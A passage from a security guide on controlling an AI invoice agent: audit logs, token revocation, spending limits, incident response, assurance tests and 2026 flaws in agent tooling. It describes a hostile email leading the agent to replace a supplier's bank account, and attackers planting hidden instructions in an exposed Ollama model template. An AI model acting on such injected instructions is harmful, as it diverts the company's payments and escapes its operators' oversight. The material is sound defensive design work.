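An intruder who controls the whole log could change an entry and recalculate every later hash. To make such changes detectable, the company can regularly send the latest hash to a transparency log, preferably one that somebody else runs. A transparency log only accepts additions and returns a signed receipt for each. The intruder could still rewrite the company's copy, but it would no longer match the receipts issued before the change.

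The chain preserves records whether or not they are true. An attacker who took over the gateway could record a payment of 4,200 euros and send the bank a request for 4,800. Signed evidence of which software was running would make this harder, but Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design can't deal with a service that refuses to record what happened, or with operators who all collude.

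The company should therefore compare its log with records it doesn't control. If the gateway's log contains 42 payments and the bank statement contains 43, one payment may have bypassed the gateway.

### Keeping secrets and private text out

A full trace of the invoice agent would contain supplier emails, bank details and perhaps access tokens. OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out message content unless the operator asks for it. Beacon records everything by default, but has settings that omit or redact prompts, command output and file changes.

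AAIF recommends removing sensitive data before it leaves the company's systems, and keeping full text only for failed runs, a sample of other runs or an explicit debugging session. It also warns that `baggage`, a field for extra information sent along with the trace, often travels further than people expect. A supplier's bank details in that field could reach an outside service.

Kasselman and colleagues advise logging an identifier or a hash of an access token instead of the token itself. The company can also log a hash of an email and keep the text in a separate store with stricter access. The company can then delete the text once it is no longer needed, without breaking the hash chain.

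An ordinary hash does little to protect a value that someone can guess. A person with a list of suppliers' account numbers could hash each one and look for a match in the log. The sample record therefore uses HMAC, which requires a secret key that the company keeps outside the log. Logging a reference to the supplier register instead would also hide the number, but if an attacker had changed the register, investigators couldn't tell from the reference which account received the money.

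If an outside firm runs the checking agent, even the trace can reveal too much, such as how many agents took part. The company can instead give the firm a random identifier and keep a private record of which trace it refers to.

### How quickly access ends

Suppose the purchase-order server accepts access tokens that last ten minutes and checks each one locally, by verifying its signature and expiry time. The invoice agent receives a token at 09:00, and the company revokes it at 09:02. The local check doesn't detect the revocation, so the server accepts the token until 09:10. At one order per second, a thief with the token could read 480 more orders in those eight minutes, and the company could not undo the disclosure.

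Tokens that last one minute would reduce this gap to at most a minute, but the agent would need up to ten times as many. The company must also revoke the agent's refresh token, or the agent can use it to get a new access token.

With token introspection, the server queries the authorisation server to check whether a token is still active. If it does this on every request, revocation takes effect at once. It can also cache each response for a while, which reduces the number of queries but delays revocation.

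With the OpenID Shared Signals Framework, services subscribe to security events, such as a revoked session or a higher risk level, and the sender notifies them. The framework has one set of event types for changes to sessions and access, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), and another for compromised accounts, Risk Incident Sharing and Coordination (RISC). Under the AIMS draft, subscribing is optional, but a service that receives a revocation must stop using its stored tokens and decisions.

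If a signal takes two seconds to arrive, the options compare as follows:

| How the server checks the token | When it stops accepting the token | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Locally | 09:10:00 | Nothing outside the server until the token expires |
| Locally, with shared signals | 09:02:02, or 09:10:00 if the signal is lost | Delivery of the signal |
| Introspection, with answers stored for one minute | 09:03:00 at the latest | The authorisation server, about once a minute |
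| Introspection on every request | 09:02:00 | The authorisation server, on every request |

Introspection adds little delay for the invoice agent. If each check takes 20 milliseconds, 800 tool calls a week take 16 seconds longer in total. Relying on the authorisation server is a bigger concern, because an outage would stop all the agent's work. But most invoices can wait an hour, so the company should still check every request online. A service with thousands of requests per second might do better with short-lived tokens, local checks and shared signals.

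### Two agents and one purchase

A valid token doesn't show how much of a limit other agents have already used. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an agent that is allowed to buy one item and delegates the job to two purchasing agents, each with a limit of one. Each obeys its limit, but together they can buy two items.

A shared counter doesn't solve this if the agents read it first and update it later. Both could read that one purchase remains before either has subtracted it. The system must check the counter and reserve the purchase in one indivisible step, which a database can do with a single command:

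```sql
UPDATE task_limits
SET remaining = remaining - 1
WHERE task_id = 'buy-printer' AND remaining >= 1;
```

The first agent's command changes the counter from one to zero, so the gateway lets that agent buy the printer. The second agent's command leaves the counter at zero because there is nothing left to reserve, so the gateway refuses the purchase.

The same method can enforce the daily limit of 8,000 euros across three copies of the invoice agent. If two copies each try to pay 4,200 euros, the first reserves its amount and the second fails because only 3,800 euros remain.

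### Retries and unknown outcomes

If the connection breaks before the bank confirms a payment of 4,200 euros, the gateway retries with the same operation identifier so that the bank doesn't pay twice. The gateway also stores the identifier with the reservation, so the retry doesn't reserve another 4,200 euros.

The operation identifier has to stay the same when a client resends a request, so it must be separate from the MCP request number. Under Model Context Protocol (2026), a client that loses the response must send the request again with a new number.

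Even a stable identifier can fail to prevent duplicates when an agent changes its plan. Ordinary software repeats the same request after a timeout, but Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may change the arguments, split the request or switch tools. The invoice agent might retry a payment of 4,200 euros as two payments of 2,100 euros. Each would get a new operation identifier, so the bank would treat them as new payments. If the original payment had also gone through, the supplier could receive 8,400 euros.

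The gateway can prevent this by also reserving money against the invoice. Once the first attempt has reserved the full 4,200 euros, nothing remains for the two smaller payments. Two genuine instalments would still work because their total would not exceed the amount owed. But every tool that can move money has to use the same reservations, or the agent could pay again through one that doesn't.

The gateway should keep the reservation until the bank confirms the outcome. If the payment went through, the reservation becomes a completed payment. If the bank has no record of the payment, the request may still be in a queue, so the gateway should release the money only after the bank confirms that it has cancelled or rejected the request.

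Some services can cancel a request, some can recognise duplicates and some can report an outcome, but a service that refuses duplicates may not reveal whether the first request succeeded. If nobody resolves a reservation, an honest supplier would go unpaid, so the company should assign unresolved reservations to a person after a fixed time, such as one working day.

### Stopping a misused agent

Suppose a clerk notices that the invoice agent has replaced a supplier's account number in the register after reading a hostile email. Some payments are already on their way to the bank. The company could respond in this order:

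1. Revoke the agent's access. The gateway blocks the agent's identifier first, which stops new payments immediately. An administrator then revokes its access and refresh tokens, deletes its SPIRE registration entry and sends a shared signal to other services. Services that don't receive signals need to block the identifier themselves, because the agent's current certificate works until it expires. The log records who withdrew access, when and why.
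2. Halt the sub-agents. Revoking the invoice agent's token may not cancel tokens that other agents obtained from it through token exchange. The company uses the delegation records to find those agents, revokes the authority they received and cancels their queued work. If the checking agent also works for another department, it can keep the access it has for that work. Before stopping any process, an administrator saves the email, the model's output and the agent's memory for investigators.
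3. Establish the outcome of pending payments. Revocation doesn't cancel a request that the bank already has. The company lists every operation without a final result, asks the bank to cancel it if possible and otherwise asks whether it went through. Until the bank answers, the money stays reserved. The company also compares the gateway's log with the bank statement and tries to recover any fraudulent payments.
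4. Restore access. The company corrects the supplier register, removes false entries from the agent's memory and takes away the agent's permission to change account numbers. It then repeats the attack in the test system. If the attack fails, the agent receives new credentials and a low daily limit at first. Tasks from before the incident need fresh authorisation, because a manager may have approved one of them on the basis of the attacker's account number.

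## Testing whether the whole system holds

Repeating an attack after an incident shows whether the company has closed that path. Other paths may still be open even if every component works as designed, because one component can fail to pass a restriction on to the next.

Suppose a British supplier sends an invoice for 4,900 pounds. The gateway passes the amount to Cedar as 490,000, and Cedar allows the payment because the number is below the limit of 500,000. At 1.15 euros to the pound, the payment costs the company 5,635 euros, without approval from finance. Cedar compared the numbers correctly, and the bank paid what the gateway requested. The proof about the limit is still correct too, because it covers only the number and not the currency.

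### The condition for the whole system

Zhou and Zhang give a condition that rules out such failures:

```text
α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧
```

| Symbol | Meaning | In the invoice system |
|---|---|---|
| P | The approved policy | The payment rule that finance agreed to |
| M(P) | The credentials and enforcement rules that implement it | Access tokens, the gateway, the Cedar file and the network rules |
| E(M(P)) | Every effect that those controls allow | Every transfer that could reach the bank |
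| α | A translation of these effects into the policy's terms | Turns 4,900 pounds into 5,635 euros, and an account number into a supplier |
| ⟦P⟧ | The effects that the policy permits | Every transfer within the payment rule |

The implementation must allow only effects that the approved policy permits. The payment in pounds breaks this condition, and the company can fix this by having the gateway convert amounts to euros or reject other currencies.

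The condition covers everything the agent could do, whether or not it has ever done it. If the company forgot to cancel a bank key that predates the gateway, the system fails the condition even if no program has used the key since.

An implementation may be stricter than the policy. If the gateway's copy of the supplier register is an hour old, the gateway will block payments to a supplier that finance has just approved. The company loses some useful work, but the condition still holds. For rules about totals, such as the daily limit, or about the order of events, the condition applies to whole histories instead of single actions.

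### What the company must know about its tools

The company can't check the condition without knowing what each tool can do, and a tool's name and arguments don't reveal all of its effects. Zhou and Zhang propose effect contracts, which describe the resources a tool may access, the data it may send, who receives the data and what the tool may change. A contract for the payment tool could look like this:

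```yaml
tool: pay
reads: [purchase order, supplier register]
sends:
  - data: [account, amount, order number]
    to: bank
  - data: [amount, order number]
    to: supplier's email address
changes: [one transfer from the company's account]
later: [one retry after a timeout]
unknown: []
```

The email to the supplier is easy to miss because it doesn't appear in the tool call. If the contract omits the email, checking the contract against the policy can't reveal that the tool discloses data. If the contract lists effects that the tool can't produce, the check may block permitted work.

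A developer can find some of a tool's effects by analysing the code, and others from logs or a trial run in a sandbox. For a hosted tool, the company may have only the vendor's description and the tool's observed behaviour, so the contract should state which effects remain unknown. Each new version needs a fresh comparison.

Software can check the condition automatically under three assumptions. The policy and contracts must be written in a language, such as Datalog, that is simple enough for a program to always compute the answer. The translation must cover every effect a call could have, and no route may bypass the controls.

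MCP also covers more than tool calls. A server can offer the agent documents and prompts, or ask the agent's model to generate text. Millstone and colleagues point out that these need separate checks, which their released proxy doesn't provide. If the company's gateway checks only tool calls, it should block other kinds of message until someone has written rules for them.

### An assurance table for the invoice agent

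Millstone and colleagues, who work for the software company Redpanda, separate what they proved about their design from what they tested in the code and what they measured in experiments. The company can keep the same distinctions in an assurance table, which records the evidence for each security claim and what would make that evidence worthless:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Test that should fail |
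|---|---|---|---|
| Only the invoice agent can request payments | Configuration: the gateway accepts one SPIFFE identity | No other program can obtain that identity | Request a payment with the checking agent's certificate |
| A token works for one service only | Test of each service | No service has changed since the test | Send the purchase-order server a valid token for another service |
| Money goes only to the supplier on the order | Proof about the Cedar policy | The register and the order are correct | Pay an unknown account, then another registered supplier |
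| Finance approves payments over 5,000 euros | Proof about the Cedar policy | The gateway supplies the amount in euros and the real approval status | Pay 4,900 pounds without approval |
| Every payment goes through the gateway | Configuration: network rules and a single bank credential | Nobody has kept an old key | Call the bank directly from the agent's machine |
| A broken check stops payments | Test of the gateway | The test covered each way the check can break | Stop the policy engine and request a valid payment |
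| The agent loads only reviewed tools | Configuration: package hashes | The hashes cover all the code that runs | Change one line of the purchase-order server |

The tester should run these tests against the fake bank. Before each one, the tester makes a normal payment to confirm that the system works, then changes a single condition. If the token with the wrong audience has also expired, the server might reject it for being expired without checking the audience. The log should contain the expected reason for each refusal, and the fake bank's records should show that no money moved.

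The tester should try the direct call from the agent program, the container that runs the foreign-tax skill and the purchase-order server. The tester should also check the network rules and credentials separately, because a blocked connection doesn't show whether an old key still works. When the network allows connections to the fake bank, every credential except the gateway's should fail.

A policy engine can fail while still running. It may respond too late, return an error or start with no policy loaded. The gateway should refuse the payment in each case.

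The company cannot run the tool test on a server that a vendor hosts, so the table should list the vendor's honesty as an untested assumption. The company should repeat the other tests whenever a component changes, including when it updates a security tool.

### When a security tool lets the attacker in

The gateway holds the company's only bank credential, so an attacker may gain more by taking over the gateway than by misleading the agent. Several attacks and flaws affected tools of this kind in 2026.

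Many projects run Trivy, an open-source vulnerability scanner, when they build their software. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) traces its compromise to a configuration mistake that let attackers take an access token in late February. The Trivy team replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some. On 19 March, the attackers used the remaining access to publish a malicious version of the scanner. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version tags of a related component to malicious code. The scan still ran while the malware stole credentials, so users saw the results they expected.

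The team removed the malicious files about three hours later. Three days after that, the attackers got back in and published two more malicious versions.

The attack spread to LiteLLM, an open-source gateway between programs and language models. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, blame a compromised copy of the Trivy scanner in LiteLLM's build system. The build had not pinned Trivy's version, and all its steps shared one environment that contained long-lived publishing credentials. On 24 March, attackers uploaded two malicious LiteLLM versions to PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages.

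PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before the registry blocked them. Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, put the exposure at about 40 minutes, but PyPI's account is more reliable because PyPI operates the registry and breaks its figure down into stages. The download count doesn't show how many organisations lost credentials. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) gives a figure of 2,500, but this comes from an AI-generated summary that doesn't explain how the organisations were counted.

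LiteLLM replaced its credentials, began separating its build steps and moved towards short-lived publishing credentials. Anyone who had run a malicious version had to replace every credential on the affected machine.

A month later, LiteLLM disclosed a serious flaw of its own. CVE Program's *LiteLLM* (2026) describes an SQL injection flaw in the code that checks callers' API keys. An attacker without a valid key could read the gateway's database and perhaps change it, which could expose the credentials the gateway manages. Version 1.83.7 fixes the flaw.

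ThaiCERT's *SQL Injection Vulnerability Found in LiteLLM* (2026) reports that attackers tried to exploit the flaw within about 36 hours of its disclosure. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of exploited flaws on 8 May, ten days after disclosure, so a company that waited for the listing would have patched too late to block the first attempts.

Docker's MCP Gateway runs MCP servers in containers to protect the host machine. GitLab's *CVE-2026-55887* (2026) describes a flaw that let a malicious container image take over the host, because text in the image's label could change the command that started the container. Docker fixed this in version 0.42.2. According to CERT-RENATER, the security team of France's research network, the gateway now takes only descriptive information from the label.

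### The NemoClaw flaw

NemoClaw is an open-source NVIDIA tool that sets up the agent OpenClaw inside an OpenShell sandbox. It can connect the agent to Ollama, a program that runs language models on the user's own machine. *Drive-By Agent Hijacking* (Itach and Luz, 2026) found that this combination exposed the model to outsiders. The flaw, CVE-2026-65105, arose because a setting that was safe in one component became unsafe when used with another.

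By default, Ollama accepts connections only from its own machine, which excludes connections from containers, so NemoClaw made it listen on every network interface. Ollama doesn't require a password, and with this setting it also skips one of its two checks against requests from web pages. A malicious page could then control Ollama through the user's browser, and other devices on the local network could reach it directly.

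An attacker with this access could add instructions to the template that turns each conversation into input for the model. The instructions would affect every later conversation and be hidden from both the user and the agent program. OpenShell would still restrict the agent's files and network connections, but the attacker could misuse any access the agent legitimately had. In the invoice system, the gateway would still block a payment to the wrong account.

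The official description understates the problem. OpenCVE's *Unauthenticated Access to NVIDIA NemoClaw Inference Service* (2026) rates the flaw 8.1 out of 10 and lists information disclosure and denial of service as effects, but omits control over the model's instructions. CISA's list of exploited flaws did not include this flaw when the record appeared on 25 August.

NVIDIA patched the flaw in August, according to eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026). The security company Aviatrix calls the repair partial, because version 0.0.35 fixes the flaw on macOS and Linux but Windows users get only warnings. A user can test the repair by trying to reach Ollama from another device on the network, which should fail. Anyone who ran an exposed version should also compare the model's template with a clean copy, since closing the network port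 doesn't remove instructions an attacker has already added.

Doussot (2024), in *Technical Advisory*, reported a similar flaw in Ollama itself, and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-64443* (2025) describes one in Docker's MCP Gateway that affected servers behind the gateway when it listened on a network port. The company should therefore check from a browser and from a second machine whether any of its agent's local services respond.

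### What signatures and build records cover

Build provenance is a signed record of the source code and build system that produced a file. Like a publisher's signature on a release, it can help a company detect a package that came from somewhere unexpected, but it doesn't show that the code is safe.

LiteLLM's attackers uploaded their packages directly to PyPI, bypassing the project's normal release process. PyPI supports attestations, a form of provenance that can reveal such an upload, and LiteLLM adopted the publishing method they rely on after the attack. Trivy's attackers got the project's own release system to build the malicious scanner. A provenance record could have correctly listed that system as the builder, so users would also have had to check whether the source code was legitimate.

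Labels on a download page can mislead too. Aqua Security reports that GitHub displayed an "Immutable" badge next to the redirected Trivy tags, possibly because the attackers locked them after making the change. The company advises pinning the full commit hash, which identifies the exact source code.

PyPI also recommends a cooldown, which makes an installer ignore packages published in the last few days. The three LiteLLM and Trivy cases show how these protections differ:

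| Problem | Pinned hash of an earlier version | Provenance check | Three-day cooldown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious LiteLLM packages | Blocks them | Can reveal that the normal release process didn't publish them | Blocks them |
| Malicious Trivy release | Blocks it | May pass | Blocks it |
| SQL injection in LiteLLM | Keeps the flaw if the pinned version has it | Passes | May delay the fix |

After the March attack, LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) listed versions that its team had compared with the source code and found free of malware. Eight of the Python packages on that list, from 1.81.16 to 1.82.6, contained the SQL injection flaw. Version 1.83.0, the first release from the repaired build system, also contained it. The list was correct about the malware, but a company that pinned one of these vulnerable versions had to update again within weeks.

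A cooldown therefore needs an exception for urgent fixes. PyPI notes that the update tools Dependabot and Renovate make this exception by default.

### Who maintains the tools

Repairs depend on someone continuing to maintain the project. In its October count, Agent Security Index found acquisition records for 23 of 83 tools, with 14 of those records first dated 2026. The count includes commercial products, and two of the records refer to the same deal. Acquisitions were most common among audit and observability tools (six of 12) and least common among MCP gateways and scanners (one of 14).

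An acquisition can bring a project more money and staff, or the new owner may lose interest. Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, the maker of the filter LLM Guard, in 2025. LLM Guard's maintainers archived it a year later, though the purchase may not have been the reason. Helicone, a tool for recording model calls, is only in maintenance mode. The open gateway agentgateway moved to the Agentic AI Foundation in June 2026, which makes it less dependent on a single company's plans.

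An open licence lets users continue an abandoned project, but few companies that pay invoices could maintain a security gateway themselves. Before choosing a gateway, a company should check how many people can publish a release and how the project handled its last serious flaw. According to Zero Day Initiative's *Docker MCP Plugin OCI Image Label Parsing Argument Injection* (2026), Docker received the report of its gateway flaw on 20 May, and the coordinated advisory appeared five weeks later, on 24 June.

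Ownership can also affect testing. OpenAI owns promptfoo and NVIDIA owns garak, and both make models that customers may want to test. Because the scanners are open source, outsiders can inspect their attacks and detectors. A company that tests a model with its maker's own scanner should still run a second scanner and check some results by hand, since any detector can be wrong.

### Risk lists and official standards

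A mapping to OWASP's risks, like the one for Microsoft's toolkit, shows which risks a product is meant to address, but only running attacks with and without the product can show whether it protects against them. For example, a mapping would probably have listed supply-chain risk as covered for LiteLLM's build system because it included a vulnerability scanner, yet attackers obtained the publishing credentials through that scanner.

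Official standards for agents are still at an early stage. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to support industry standards, open protocols and research on agent security. That month, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation, proposing a project to demonstrate how to apply existing identity standards to agents.

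NIST's ten principles for agent identity followed in October. They can help a company review its design, but they don't replace tests of the finished system.

Government agencies already issue warnings about particular tools. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026) covers NemoClaw and OpenShell, and users of either can follow such notices to learn when to update.

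### Measuring the authority that remains

Benchmarks such as AgentDojo measure what an agent does. An agent could pay every invoice correctly in such a test while holding a token that lets it pay any account. Zhou and Zhang argue that evaluators should also measure the unauthorised effects that remain possible, and none of the benchmarks they discuss measures both. ToolPrivBench comes closer by testing whether agents choose a powerful tool when a weaker one would be enough, but it still measures only the agent's choices.

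Zhou and Zhang propose a benchmark that would give each task an explicit set of permissions and separate rules for judging the effects, so an agent could take any permitted route. Testers would change the conditions during a run, for example by withdrawing a permission while two copies of an agent retry the same purchase. They would record blocked attempts separately from completed violations, along with permitted actions that the controls refused, permissions the agent never used, approval requests and running costs.

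Existing experiments also leave out controls that matter for payments. The benchmark by Millstone and colleagues, for example, doesn't test long-lasting approval requests or limits on totals over time, so it provides no evidence about the invoice agent's approval process or daily cap.

The company can itself measure part of the excess authority. Suppose its register contains 300 suppliers, each with one account. If the Cedar policy only requires a registered account, the controls allow payment for an order to go to any of the 300, although the approved rule permits only one, so the excess is 299 accounts per order. Requiring the account to match the supplier on the order reduces the excess to zero. An agent that always chose the right account would get the same score on a behavioural test under either policy.
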